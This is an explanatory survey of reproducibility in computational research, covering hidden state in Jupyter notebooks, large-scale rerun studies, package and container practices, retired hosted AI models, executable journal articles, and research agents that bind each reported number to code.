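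Plainbook takes a third approach, linear execution. It saves the state of memory after every cell and always runs cell i from the state saved after cell i−1. Cell 2 therefore starts from the list of four values every time the author runs it. De Alfaro and colleagues designed Plainbook for people who describe each step in ordinary language and let an AI model write the code. These users can't easily inspect variables, and would be confused if running the same description twice gave two answers.

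Plainbook's saved states cover only what is in Python's memory. If a cell adds a student to a database and the author runs it twice, the database gains two students. Plainbook can also reuse a cell's saved result instead of running the cell again, so if a data file changes on disk, the author has to clear the saved states to be sure of using the new version. De Alfaro and colleagues report that Plainbook worked well for a university committee's data analysis, but they did not run a controlled evaluation.

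The remedies would treat a second run of cell 2 as follows:

| Software | Effect of running `del x[-1]` a second time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Jupyter | The list loses the 8, and cell 3 then prints 5 | All the routes above |
| Restart and run all | The restart undoes it, and cell 3 prints 6 | Old files, long waits |
| marimo | The list loses the 8, with no automatic rerun of cell 3 | Changes inside objects, files |
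| FlowBook | None, because it rejects the first run | Cells marked as diagnostic |
| Plainbook | None, because the cell starts from the saved list of four | Databases, files that change |

### Edits that reactive notebooks missed

*When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* (Lu, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the reactive approach works. Each test case consists of a notebook, one edit to it, and the exact set of cells that have to run again afterwards. The correct state is the one the edited notebook would reach if it were run from top to bottom in a fresh environment.

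The researchers built two sets of test cases. For the first, they looked through about 100 notebooks published with recent machine-learning conference papers and discarded those with missing data, unresolvable package conflicts or a need for special graphics hardware, which left twelve. They asked the language model Claude to propose realistic edits to each, corrected the proposals by hand, and ended up with 38. For the second set, they wrote 87 small artificial notebooks, each isolating one feature of the programming language.

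Claude was asked for edits whose effects pass through compiled libraries or files, and was told that reactive notebooks can't handle such cases. This suits a test meant to find weaknesses, but it means the failure rates don't estimate how often an ordinary edit goes wrong.

Lu and colleagues tested marimo, Observable and IPyflow, but not Pluto. IPyflow is a reactive add-on for Jupyter that monitors code as it runs. They tested only IPyflow on the real notebooks, because Observable can't run Python and some of the notebooks would have needed rewriting for marimo. Observable's lack of Python support also limited it to 36 of the artificial cases. A system also passed if it detected code it doesn't support and refused to run it.

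On the artificial notebooks the results were:

| Kind of edit | IPyflow | marimo | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a variable a new value | Correct every time | Correct every time | Correct every time |
| Redefining a variable from another cell | Correct in 13 of 14 | Refused to run | Refused to run |
| Changing an object in place | Correct in 34 of 45 | Unsupported, no warning | Unsupported, no warning |
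| Files and random numbers | No warning, correct by luck in 1 of 10 | No warning | Not tested |

On the real notebooks, IPyflow handled all 13 edits that assigned or reassigned a variable, but failed on 4 of the 20 that changed an object in place. In one failure, an edit to a notebook about flu vaccines added a function that removes part of a data table and called it on a table named `df_factual`. The function refers to that table as `df`. IPyflow tracks names, so it didn't detect that both referred to the same table, and later cells that used `df_factual` kept their old outputs. It also missed changes made by compiled libraries such as NumPy, whose inner workings Python can't observe. IPyflow's developers have since fixed some related faults that Lu and colleagues reported.

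Lu and colleagues excluded from the tests anything that can change independently of the notebook, such as a shared file or an online service. They consider it nearly impossible to keep a notebook consistent with such things. If a cell downloads today's figures, no analysis of the notebook's code will reveal that they have changed since yesterday.

IPyflow also reran far too many cells. On the real notebooks it executed 2.8 times as many as necessary, not much better than the 3.3 times for rerunning everything. After a small change to one model's settings, it refitted two unrelated models, which wasted about 25 minutes. marimo and Observable reran only the necessary cells in every case that they supported and got right, but they manage this by supporting less. For a paper that is about to go out, restarting and running everything seems the safer choice. It was the only method that passed all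 the tests, although Lu and colleagues' version also deleted the files that the notebook had created, which an author would have to do by hand.

### When an AI agent runs the cells

Research agents often work in the same kind of persistent session. *I-PTC* (2026), which describes one such system, argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people, because a log records an agent's cells, outputs and errors in the order they ran, and the agent can consult the whole log before its next step. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

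The same system keeps whatever a cell did before it crashed, so that the agent doesn't lose completed work. Wang and colleagues warn about this situation. If the agent corrects the faulty line and reruns the whole cell, the code before that line runs twice. Anyone who read the log closely would see this, but a reader who receives only the final notebook would be no better off than the reader of the example with the missing 8.

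### How often hidden state changes a published number

Nobody knows how often notebook results depend on hidden state in practice, and these tests can't show it. Freund and colleagues measured what could go wrong in notebooks that had run cleanly, and Lu and colleagues chose edits that were likely to cause trouble.

The closest evidence comes from Macke and colleagues, who replayed real sessions. Jupyter's Python kernel keeps a history of every cell a person runs, and some people had uploaded theirs to GitHub, perhaps unintentionally. The researchers recovered about 51,000 sessions from these histories. They dropped sessions with fewer than 50 cell runs, those that used outside services or missing files, and those in which most cells failed on replay, which left 666. In 117 of these (about 18%), the person at least once ran a cell that used a stale value.

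That figure could overstate or understate the problem. The researchers kept only long sessions, which give people more chances to slip. A stale value also doesn't always change the result, and the person may have noticed and rerun the right cells a minute later. But the method looks for stale values, so it would not necessarily catch a cell that somebody ran once too often. The study did not trace any session to a published paper.

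Rerunning a published notebook can't by itself show whether its results depended on hidden state. If a clean run gives 6 where the paper has 5, the cause might be hidden state, a newer software package or a different random seed. Many notebooks also stop with an error before they print anything. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the history of the session that produced the number. The kernel already records this history on the author's computer, and authors could publish it with the notebook.

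## Rerunning published notebooks: missing data and broken dependencies

When researchers rerun published notebooks in bulk, most of the notebooks stop with an error. Usually the person rerunning the notebook doesn't have something it needs, such as a data file or a particular version of a software package. Such a failure leaves the published number untested, but isn't by itself evidence that the number is wrong.

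### From notebooks found to outputs matched

In the largest study, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected about 1.45 million notebooks from code repositories created on GitHub between 2013 and April 2018. They tried to run every distinct Python notebook whose cell numbers gave one clear running order, with a limit of five minutes each. About 24% ran to the end, and 4% gave the same results as the saved notebook.

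GitHub holds coursework and tutorials as well as research, so these rates aren't specific to research. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked only at notebooks linked from research articles. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for articles that mention both Jupyter and GitHub. They then followed the links and reran the Python notebooks automatically. They did this in 2021 and again in 2023, when there were nearly three times as many notebooks.

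| Step | GitHub, Pimentel and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2021 run | Biomedical papers, 2023 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks found | 1,450,071 | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| Notebooks tried | 863,878 | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Software environment ready | 788,813 | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end | 208,323 (24.1%) | 396 (9.5%) | 1,203 (7.6%) |
| Gave the same output | 34,836 (4.0%) | 245 (5.9%) | 879 (5.6%) |

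The percentages are shares of the notebooks tried. In the 2023 run, 879 of the 1,203 notebooks that finished (73%) matched. Far more were lost one step earlier, when 9,100 of the 10,388 notebooks with installed packages stopped with an error. Python couldn't find or load a package in 6,588 cases and couldn't find or open a file in 1,249. Another 390 notebooks used an undefined variable, which can be a sign of hidden state.

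These counts probably understate how often data is missing. Python stops at the first error, and Pimentel and colleagues found that most notebooks load their packages near the top. If a package and a data file are both missing, the automated count records only the missing package.

### Nineteen notebooks from *Nature*

Someone who repairs a notebook's errors by hand can continue past the first one. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, using papers from *Nature*, which requires a code availability statement whenever custom code is central to a result. Of the journal's 1,239 articles from 2024, 694 had one. They followed the links to GitHub and to Zenodo, a public research archive, and excluded very large repositories and code that the papers' authors hadn't written. That left 518 repositories, 155 of which contained Jupyter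 notebooks.

They sampled repositories at random, took one notebook from each, and stopped after 19, when new notebooks no longer revealed new kinds of failure. For each notebook, they created a fresh environment, installed the packages the code called for, and followed any instructions the authors had left. They allowed up to an hour for errors unrelated to the environment. When a data file was missing, they looked for it in the repository and in the article's data availability statement, or tried to generate it.

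| Outcome | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Ran fully and gave the expected results | 2 |
| Unknown | 2 |
| Failed because data files were missing | 11 |
| Failed because of packages | 4 |

One of the two successes needed a change to a file path, which its documentation explained. Of the two unknown cases, one needed a file that the researchers couldn't find within the hour because the dataset was so large. The other was well documented but didn't finish running in time, and the researchers thought it would probably have worked. For the 11 notebooks without data, the files were neither in the repository nor linked from the data availability statement. Many of these notebooks had a placeholder where the file's location should be, with no hint of how to get the file.

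Nineteen notebooks are too few to estimate a success rate for *Nature*. Even in a simple random sample, 2 successes out of 19 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 33%. The causes of failure are more informative. Missing data explains 11 of the 15 clear failures here, but only about one in seven of the errors in the automated biomedical study. Part of the difference probably arose because Kashiwa and colleagues had already repaired the packages where they could, so more notebooks ran far enough to need their data.

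### When two outputs count as the same

For the notebooks that finish, researchers have to decide what counts as the same output. The GitHub study used the strictest rule, comparing the saved and new outputs character by character. Its comparison included the run numbers that Jupyter prints beside cells, so a notebook with a gap in its numbering could not match. About 77% of the notebooks with a clear running order had such a gap. The 4% would therefore have been low even if every notebook had computed the same values.

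Exact comparison overstates failure in other ways too. A cell that prints today's date will give different output on another day. Python includes the memory address when it prints some objects, and that address changes from run to run. Random numbers also change unless the author has fixed the seed. Jupyter saves a chart as encoded image data, which a new version of the drawing software can change by shifting a label or slightly altering a color.

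Hossain, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, replace the verdict of same or different with a score from 0 to 1. The rule depends on the type of output:

| Output | How the score works |
|---|---|
| Single number | 1 if the values are equal, or within 0.000000001 for decimals |
| Date, memory address or file path | 1, even if the two differ |
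| Data table | The share of matching entries in the rows and columns that both versions have |
| Text | How many characters match and in what order, with a bonus for a shared beginning |
| Image | How similar the structure is, with less weight on colour and size |

The score was tried on 15 notebooks collected from GitHub in 2018 and rerun in 2023, chosen because their outputs had changed. Of 50 changed outputs in the main test, 19 scored above zero, and 14 of those were data tables. All 12 changed outputs that were single numbers scored zero. One chart showed the same curves in different colours and without its grid, and scored 0.666.

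The text score is less convincing. One notebook originally printed a sentence saying there were 118 days until Christmas. The rerun printed the same sentence with -1793, evidently because the code was still counting down to Christmas 2018. The two sentences scored 0.977, which Hossain and colleagues consider satisfactory because the outputs are so similar, but the code computed only the number. By the same rule, "Method A leads by 3.2 points" and "Method B leads by 3.2 points" would score very highly, since they differ by one letter.

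Similarity scores can help a person decide which outputs to look at first, but they don't measure whether a difference matters, because that depends on what the paper claims. Looser matching rules also let real differences through. Pimentel and colleagues later repeated their study on a slightly smaller collection, ran the cells in different orders, and ignored harmless formatting differences. Hossain and colleagues report that the share of notebooks with matching results rose from 4.90% to 15.04%. The loosest version of that comparison left out images, so two completely different charts would have counted as a match.

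### What a failed rerun shows

Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun 15,817 biomedical notebooks. Only 324 (2%) finished with output that differed from the original. These are the only complete runs that raise doubt about a result, and many of the differences may come from random numbers or newer packages. Another 14,614 notebooks never finished, so the study gives no evidence about whether their numbers were right.

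Many failed notebooks can also be repaired. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) examined 42,546 popular notebooks, of which 34,659 didn't run, and classed only 21.3% as "truly pathologically non-executable". One repair used a language model to invent input data for notebooks whose files were missing. This can show that the code works, but it doesn't reproduce the published result, and neither did the earlier script that replaced a failed download with random numbers.

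A false result is easier to expose when its notebook runs. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper that was retracted after its notebook let others repeat the computation. If the data file had been missing, the paper would only have been counted as another failed rerun.

### Data files

The obvious remedy for missing data is to deposit the files with the code and load them using paths relative to the project folder, rather than paths that exist only on the author's laptop. Repositories generated by AI agents can have missing files too.

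Where the authors put the files also matters, because they can delete or rename a GitHub repository at any time. In 2021, 49 of the repositories from the articles Samuel and Mietchen studied were missing, and all 49 were still missing two years later. By then the larger collection had 122 dead links. An archive such as Zenodo stores a fixed copy and gives it a permanent identifier. Kashiwa and colleagues therefore used the Zenodo copy when a *Nature* paper had its code on both GitHub and Zenodo.

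An archive preserves only what authors upload. Some can't upload patient records or data they have licensed from a company, and others have more data than an archive will take. The dataset that the researchers in the *Nature* study got stuck on was available, but they couldn't find the right file in it. A list of the files each notebook reads would have helped them more than another copy of the data.

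### Package versions and lock files

A Python project can list the packages it needs in a file called `requirements.txt`. If an entry is just `pandas`, the installer fetches the newest version it can use, whereas `pandas==1.0.3` makes it fetch that version every time.

Only 13.7% of the GitHub notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues tried came from repositories with a list of required packages, and installation failed for 63% of those. Some lists had syntax errors or required conflicting package versions, and others pointed to files that were no longer online. The lists were also often incomplete. Notebooks with a list failed because of a missing package more often than notebooks without one (45% against 31%), probably because the researchers installed a standard bundle of more than 100 scientific packages for the latter.

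A good list of dependencies seems to help notebooks reproduce their original output. Among the biomedical notebooks that ran to the end in 2023, at least 353 of the 879 with identical output came from repositories that declared their dependencies, compared with only one of the 324 with different output. Samuel and Mietchen point to package versions, because they don't think random numbers or changing data could produce such a strong pattern. The pattern may rest on relatively few projects, because three quarters of all the notebooks came from repositories with at least ten of them.

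An ordinary list of packages leaves out the other packages that those packages need. Even if the author has fixed the version of pandas, the installer may choose new versions of everything pandas relies on. Samuel and Mietchen suspect that such indirect dependencies caused many of their 5,429 failed installations. A lock file records the exact version of every package, including the indirect dependencies, and often a hash of each.

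A lock file lists the package versions to install, but those versions must still be available. One of the *Nature* notebooks failed because it required a specific version of a module that the researchers could no longer download. Authors can guard against this by archiving the packages as well as the lock file.

Before Samuel and Mietchen could repeat their study after two years, they had to update their own software because its external dependencies had changed and some of its functions were outdated.

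### System libraries and containers

Packages often rely on software outside Python, such as a compiler or a graphics library, and a Python lock file doesn't cover it. A container bundles the code with its packages and the parts of the operating system they use, including this outside software, so that everything runs the same way on another computer. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Binder, a free service, builds one from a repository's configuration files and opens the notebook in a web browser.

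Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tested how much containers built after publication can improve the reproducibility of notebooks. They took 443 notebooks from the earlier biomedical collection and wrote software that reads each repository's package list, adds any package that the code loads but the list omits, and builds a container. This resolved 66.7% of the earlier failures that involved dependencies. Even so, 53.7% of the notebooks reproduced their original outputs poorly, mainly because of remaining errors and randomness. A few notebooks did worse in a container than without one.

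This test was hard because every container used Python 3.10, even though some notebooks dated from Python 2.7, which has partly different syntax. The software also had to guess which packages the authors had used. A container that the authors built and saved when they finished the paper should do better, but nobody has compared the two on these notebooks.

Authors who publish a container often publish only the recipe, a short text file listing the steps to build it. If the recipe doesn't fix every version, rebuilding the container in five years will fetch newer software. Publishing the finished container avoids this, but it can take up several gigabytes and, like the data, it needs to be archived. A container holds only what the author put in it, so a notebook without its data will still fail.

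### Hardware and online services

A container still runs on the reader's processor and memory. Kashiwa and colleagues excluded repositories that need specialized hardware, so their results don't cover much of the work that trains large AI models. *Ten simple rules for writing and sharing computational analyses in Jupyter Notebooks*, the journal version of the advice by Rule and colleagues, lists the hardware or cloud configuration among the things authors typically need to describe, but readers still have to pay to rent that hardware.

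Different hardware can also change the last digits of a result. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Authors can set some software to use a fixed order, which is usually slower, or state how large a difference is acceptable.

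Online services can fail completely or, worse, return different data. One notebook that Hossain and colleagues reran loaded its data from a website, where the data had changed since 2018. The notebook ran without an error, but all its tables came out different. In the 2023 biomedical run, some notebooks kept sending failing requests for several days, and the researchers had to exclude them.

To guard against missing data, the author can save what the service returned, with the date, and have the notebook read the saved copy by default. The licence may forbid publishing that copy. The copy also contains only the results of the author's queries, so a reader can't use it to run a slightly different one.

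### Hosted AI models

A hosted AI model is harder to preserve than any of these, because neither the author nor the reader has a copy. The notebook sends text to a company's server and gets text back. The company can change the model or switch it off, and a container preserves only the code that makes the request.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a study that nobody can now run as specified, because four of its eight models became unavailable from the service within ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar asked each model to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, which are written instructions for an AI system, and repeated each request two to five times to rank the models by how consistently they answered.

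Sarkar had saved 293 of the raw responses, and used the saved measurements to test the ranking without making any new requests. When Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of trials, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. The models had also answered some prompts in more than one round of measurement. When Sarkar used an equally reasonable rule for combining those rounds, the results changed for four of the eight models.

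Answering other questions required access to the models themselves. Sarkar had also tried a model from DeepSeek, which returned nothing usable in 27 logged attempts. The most likely explanation is that Sarkar's program stopped waiting for responses too soon. Trying again with a longer wait would have settled the question, but the service has retired the model.

All of these were open models, so somebody with enough hardware could probably download and run them elsewhere. That would be close to a rerun, though the new setup might not match the company's. With a closed model, even this is impossible. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study, and during the work Anthropic announced the retirement of one of the models used, `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. All runs with it had to be finished before the deadline. The date in the name identifies a fixed version,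 so readers can identify exactly which model was used, but naming it in a paper doesn't keep it available.

Retired models are only part of the problem in this kind of research. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started from 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and could partly reproduce only two. Most of the obstacles were the same as in other software research, and model retirement was the only one specific to language models. The paper regards it as exclusive to commercial models, but Sarkar's experience suggests that it also affects open models accessed through a company's server.

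Saved responses can replace the model for some purposes. Suppose a notebook asks a hosted model to label 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative, and the paper reports that 62% are positive. If the authors publish the labels with the reviews, the prompt, the model's full name, the settings and the date, a reader can recount the labels and compare them with human judgements. This shallow rebuild doesn't rerun the model, so it can't show whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the 62%, or whether the labels really came from the named model.

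The authors can also save several responses to each request, which shows how much the model's answers varied at the time. In Sarkar's study, two lists from identical requests shared between 39% and 96% of their items on average, depending on the model. If the review study includes only one saved label per review, and a reader later reruns the notebook and gets 58%, the reader can't tell whether the company has changed the model or the model always varied that much.

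## Executable articles in journals

A journal can check a paper's numbers before publication, while the authors still have the data and a computer on which the code runs. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* has required authors to submit their data and code since it began in 2005, and it pays a graduate student to run the code. *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (Eubank, 2016) reports that in 14 (58%) of the 24 empirical papers checked between September 2012 and November 2015, the results differed from the output of the authors' own code.

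Some differences were small and probably came from rounding while copying. In other papers, regression coefficients had the wrong sign or the wrong label, or the number of observations was far off. Authors often had to replace whole columns or tables, even though they had known that somebody would run their code. Most of the problems arose because authors had changed their code without updating the manuscript or had made mistakes copying results into it. Binding is meant to prevent these errors, such as the outdated 3.8 in the example of methods A and B.

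Twenty-four papers from one journal can't establish an error rate for political science as a whole, although the student who did the job from 2010 to 2012 reported similar levels of error. The check is also fairly basic. It takes about six hours and costs about $180 per paper, and nobody reads the code line by line. But the journal does require authors to submit the code that computes the paper's main findings, not just a file of saved results and the code that formats them.

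### eLife's first attempt

eLife, a non-profit journal of biology and medicine, tried to put the code into the article itself. In 2017 it started a project called the Reproducible Document Stack with two software developers, Substance and Stencila. Penfold, in *Reproducible Document Stack*, explained the problem it was meant to solve. Some researchers already wrote their papers in R Markdown or Jupyter, but to submit them to a journal they had to convert them to Word or PDF, which stripped out the code. There had been earlier experiments, including an interactive notebook that *Nature* put online in 2014, which readers ran more than 20,000 times. Substance's Michael Aufreiter said the new project would have succeeded once any scientist could easily make such a paper and submit it to a journal.

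The first result was a 2019 demonstration article based on a cancer replication study by Tim Errington of the Center for Open Science, who had already made his R Markdown file, scripts and data public. Maciocci, Aufreiter and Bentley describe in *Introducing eLife’s first computationally reproducible article* how they converted the file to JATS, a format many publishers use to store articles, and kept the code for each figure inside it. The article opened as an ordinary web page with finished figures. If a reader edited the code, the page connected to a container on Binder, which ran the new version and returned the result.

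The publisher stores the finished figures separately from the service that runs the code, so the article remains readable even if that service is slow or has shut down.

### Making and reading an Executable Research Article

eLife opened the format to its authors in 2020 under the name Executable Research Article. Only people who had already published a paper in eLife could apply, and they needed figures made in R or Python and the raw data behind them. Tsang and Maciocci, in *Welcome to a new ERA of reproducible publishing*, set out the steps. The author took a copy of the published article, used a website called Stencila Hub to convert it to a Jupyter notebook or an R Markdown file, and added the code for the figures. The author then uploaded the new version with its data, previewed it, and sent it to eLife's production team.

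The executable article accompanied the ordinary one. Readers pressed a button to start a computing session, waited for it to load, and clicked an icon to see the code behind a figure. They could then change the code, for example to plot a different range of the data, and run it again. Their changes disappeared when they closed the page, but anyone could download the whole article with its code and data and work on it elsewhere.

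The format also let authors bind tables and in-text numbers to code. They could leave some figures as fixed images, and eLife asked them to use only tabular data at first. eLife's checks were lighter than the political science journal's. Tsang and Maciocci promised "some minimal checks" that the code produced no errors, after which eLife would publish it as it was. Readers had to cite the ordinary article, so if an author found a wrong number while adding the code, the cited version would still contain it until someone issued a correction.

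Tsang and Maciocci estimated that an author would need between a few hours and three weeks to make an article executable. eLife later interviewed six authors, whose experience depended mainly on the tools they already used. Matteo Mancini, who had written his analysis in Jupyter, said the extra work was almost nil for authors who did so. Simon Tragust had a complete, annotated R script but found the process "a bit trickier than expected" and relied heavily on the project's staff. Karl Huang's paper was the first to come from a Jupyter notebook, so the staff had to update their software to publish it.

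All six were positive about the format, as expected from volunteers whose answers eLife chose to publish. None mentioned finding an error in the original paper. Matt Nolan, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, wasn't sure that the executable version explained his main result any better to a general reader. He thought its value was in letting people inspect and reuse the analysis, and he wanted funders and hiring committees to give authors credit for the extra work.

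### Whether the early articles still run

By March 2021 eLife had published six executable articles. In *Announcing the next phase of Executable Research Articles*, Guizzardi, Bentley and Maciocci laid out 18 months of further work, much of it in response to complaints. Authors had to upload a new version of the article for every fix. Some had databases too large to upload. Most of the articles shared one large container of common packages, which started quickly but didn't suit a paper that needed an unusual package. eLife also acknowledged that publishers needed to archive a complete executable copy of each article.

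eLife's collection page, *Executable Research Articles*, now lists twelve articles. It still describes the format as available for every eLife paper, which seems out of date. Karakuzu (2025), in *Toward a woven literature*, writes that nobody actively maintains the format any more. Karakuzu develops a rival service, but other evidence supports this claim. Stencila has marked the software package for its Hub as "No longer maintained", and in September 2025 the newest post on eLife's innovation blog was still a recorded demonstration of executable articles.

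It is harder to find out whether the twelve articles still run. In July 2026 the Stencila site that served them was still online and still had Nolan's files, unchanged for more than five years, but that doesn't establish that a session will start or that the code will draw the same figures. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, although testing twelve articles would probably take a few days. At the launch, eLife told authors that Stencila Hub would keep installing the old package versions their code needed, but the Hub's developer has stopped maintaining it.

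### Elsevier's contest and a permanent identifier for each result

Elsevier, a commercial publisher, made an earlier attempt in December 2010, when it announced the Executable Paper Grand Challenge, a contest with a first prize of $10,000. The chief judge hoped that papers would change from static documents into "living interactive papers" (PR Newswire, 2010). According to *Elsevier Executable Paper Grand Challenge*, a notice written after the contest, the organizers asked how to keep executable files working on future computers, how to handle very large files, and how to check code and data without giving reviewers more work.

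The winner was Collage, which let authors place working code inside a paper. Ciepiela, Harężlak and colleagues (2013) report in *The Collage Authoring Environment* that by 2013 the developers had connected Collage to ScienceDirect, Elsevier's website for journal articles. The code ran on a separate distributed computing platform called GridSpace2. In May 2013 the journal *Computers & Graphics* published a special issue of executable papers made with Collage.

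The third prize went to a quite different idea. Gavish and Donoho (2011), in *A Universal Identifier for Computational Results*, proposed to give every computed figure, table and dataset its own permanent web address. Their example is a program that damages a medical image and then tries to repair it. The author adds the word `verifiable` in front of the line that draws the repaired image:

```matlab
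verifiable figure1 = imageplot(recovered);
```

Before running the program, the author chooses a repository, a server that keeps records of computations. A journal, a university or a funder might operate it. As the program runs, a plugin records the code that produced the figure and the inputs and outputs of each important function. The repository stores this record, and the figure gets an identifier that points to it. The author then puts the identifier in the manuscript instead of an image file, and the word processor fetches the figure from the repository. A reader who follows the identifier sees how the figure was made.

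The identifier always leads to the result of one particular run, whereas an inline expression updates at every build. An author who corrects the data but forgets to change the identifier will still publish the old figure, though readers can at least see which data produced it. The scheme doesn't cover numbers in sentences.

Gavish and Donoho doubted that anyone could keep old papers running, because they expected every computing platform to vanish within a few decades. They invited sceptics to try rerunning a statistical analysis from the 1970s. A reader can usually trace where a result came from using readable code and the recorded inputs and outputs, which they said "never expire". But the records remain available only while somebody keeps the repository online, and in 2011 their repository was a pilot on the computers of Stanford's statistics department.

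The idea returned in a stricter form in a 2026 position paper by Keita and Homan. They argue that computer science conferences should require a record, impossible for the author to alter or deny later, tying a paper's numbers to a computation that really took place. Such a record would protect against edited result files, but not against a constant typed into the code, such as `gap = 3.2`.

### NeuroLibre

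NeuroLibre, a Canadian service that began in neuroscience, is the closest thing to a successor to eLife's format. It builds preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed by a journal) from their authors' notebooks and publishes them. Karakuzu, its chief developer, counted 19 in 2025, mostly about brain imaging, and said more were on the way. The total on its home page was still 19 that December.

An automated assistant and a human screener first help the author get the paper to build on a test server. Once it builds, NeuroLibre archives the container, data, code and built pages on Zenodo, each with its own permanent identifier. It also runs its own version of Binder so readers can rerun a published preprint in a browser. The newer version of the service makes live computing optional, so some future preprints may be interactive pages that readers can't rerun.

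The service is free for authors. It belongs to the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform and receives funding from the Courtois Foundation. In 2025, the platform also won a grant announced in Brain Canada's *Driving Open Science Innovation*.

The four designs put the running costs in different places and leave different things behind:

| Design | Who runs the computing | Who pays | What is left if the host closes |
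|---|---|---|---|
| eLife | Stencila | eLife, at the launch | The ordinary article, and the code and data if someone has downloaded them |
| Collage | The GridSpace2 platform | Elsevier sponsored the pilot | Probably the article without its working code |
| Identifiers for results | A journal, university or funder | Whoever runs the repository | The printed figure, with an identifier that leads nowhere |
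| NeuroLibre | NeuroLibre | Grants and a foundation | The container, data, code and pages, on Zenodo |

NeuroLibre is the best prepared for its own closure. Anyone with the archived container and data could run the paper on another computer without NeuroLibre's help. Doing so still depends on Zenodo and on future computers being able to run today's containers. But archiving files is much cheaper than keeping a server ready for every reader who might want to run the paper.

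### Few papers, and no test of errors

Twelve articles and 19 preprints are very few after so many years of work. One likely reason is that eLife asked authors to do the work after they had published, when they had little left to gain and could not even cite the executable version. But the format seems to have stalled soon after its launch, while the tools were still awkward, so the low count doesn't prove that authors would refuse a mature version. It may be better to do the work before review. Mancini's team had put its interactive figures on NeuroLibre before eLife reviewed the article, and the reviewers could open them from a link in the caption.

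The political science journal's approach has a clear advantage for catching wrong numbers because authors can't opt out. The people who volunteered at eLife were probably among those least likely to have copying errors. Tragust's script was already annotated, Nolan's lab made a point of keeping its analyses reproducible, and Sophie de Buyl's code was already on GitHub.

None of these projects was a controlled test of whether executable articles contain fewer errors. A journal could run a fairly simple one by asking a random half of its accepted authors to bind their numbers before publication, then comparing every paper with its code's output, as the political science journal does. If the usual share of papers with a mismatch is near 58%, a few dozen papers in each group would be enough to detect a large drop.

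## AI systems that tie each number to code as they write

Journals had to persuade authors to bind their numbers to code, and few authors agreed. Builders of research agents have an easier job because they can make the software require a binding in every paper it produces, and several now do. Almost all the test results below come from the people who built the systems, who also chose the tasks and judged much of the output.

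### From a sentence back to a line of code

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, data-to-paper. A user gives it a dataset and a description of the columns, and it picks a question, analyses the data and writes a short paper in about an hour. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest. Its links are still worth studying because they lead all the way from a sentence to the code.

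The language model writes the analysis code, and ordinary software runs it and saves the output. The model then writes more code to turn the output files into tables. Before the model starts the Results section, the software gives every number in this material a unique label. The model must link each number it writes to the right label. If a number has no link, or the link and the label don't match, the software sends the section back for correction.

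A paper also needs numbers that aren't in any table, such as the gap between methods A and B. For these the model writes a formula and a short explanation, roughly like this:

```latex
\num(80.6 - 77.4, "lead of method A over method B")
```

(In the real version, each of the two scores has its own link.) The software does the subtraction, prints 3.2, and lists the formula and the explanation in an appendix called Notes. A reader can click from the 3.2 to its note, then to the table containing 80.6 and 77.4, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the lines of code that produced the file.

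The model is instructed to write `[unknown]` in place of any value that the analysis never produced, and if it does, the software abandons the whole run. This is much safer than the script described earlier, which replaced a failed download with random numbers.

The software checks where the numbers in a formula came from, but it doesn't check the formula itself, which the model writes. If the model divides where it should subtract, every label will still be correct. The reader can, however, see the formula in the notes.

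### Correct tables and wrong conclusions

Ifargan and colleagues first let data-to-paper choose its own questions. They gave it a health survey with 253,680 responses and a record of which members of the US Congress interacted with each other on Twitter, and it wrote five papers on each. They then gave it two questions from published studies. The first was whether a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit had affected treatment and outcomes. The second required building several machine-learning models to predict how deep a child's breathing tube should go and comparing them with the standard formulas. The researchers checked every paper by hand.

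| Task | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own question, health survey | 5 | 1 with a serious error |
| Own question, Congress on Twitter | 5 | 1 with a serious error |
| Set question, neonatal care | 10 | 2 with errors of interpretation, 1 of which changed the overall conclusion |
| Set question, breathing tubes, all models | 10 | 90% with errors |
| Same question with fewer models | 10 for each version | 10–20% with errors |

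In all ten papers on its own questions, the tables correctly showed the results of the analysis, but two of the papers were badly wrong. The health paper's analysis was sound, but its conclusions went beyond what the analysis supported. The Congress paper's analysis was faulty, and the paper reported unfounded links between social interactions and party membership.

Ifargan and colleagues wrote these papers before they added the links, so the results don't show how papers with links perform. But links probably wouldn't have prevented either error, since the numbers already matched the code's output. A link would have taken a sceptical reader to the right lines of the Congress analysis more quickly, but the reader would still have had to notice the error. A paper can reach a false conclusion even when all its numbers are bound to code, and data-to-paper shows that this isn't a remote possibility.

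A little human help made a large difference. In three further runs on the full breathing-tube question, a person added two or three one-sentence comments, usually while the model was writing the code, and all three papers were accurate. Three runs is a small sample, but the comments were about the analysis, which the links don't check.

### A list of measurements that the writer can't change

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The system is designed to stop false numbers before the paper is complete.

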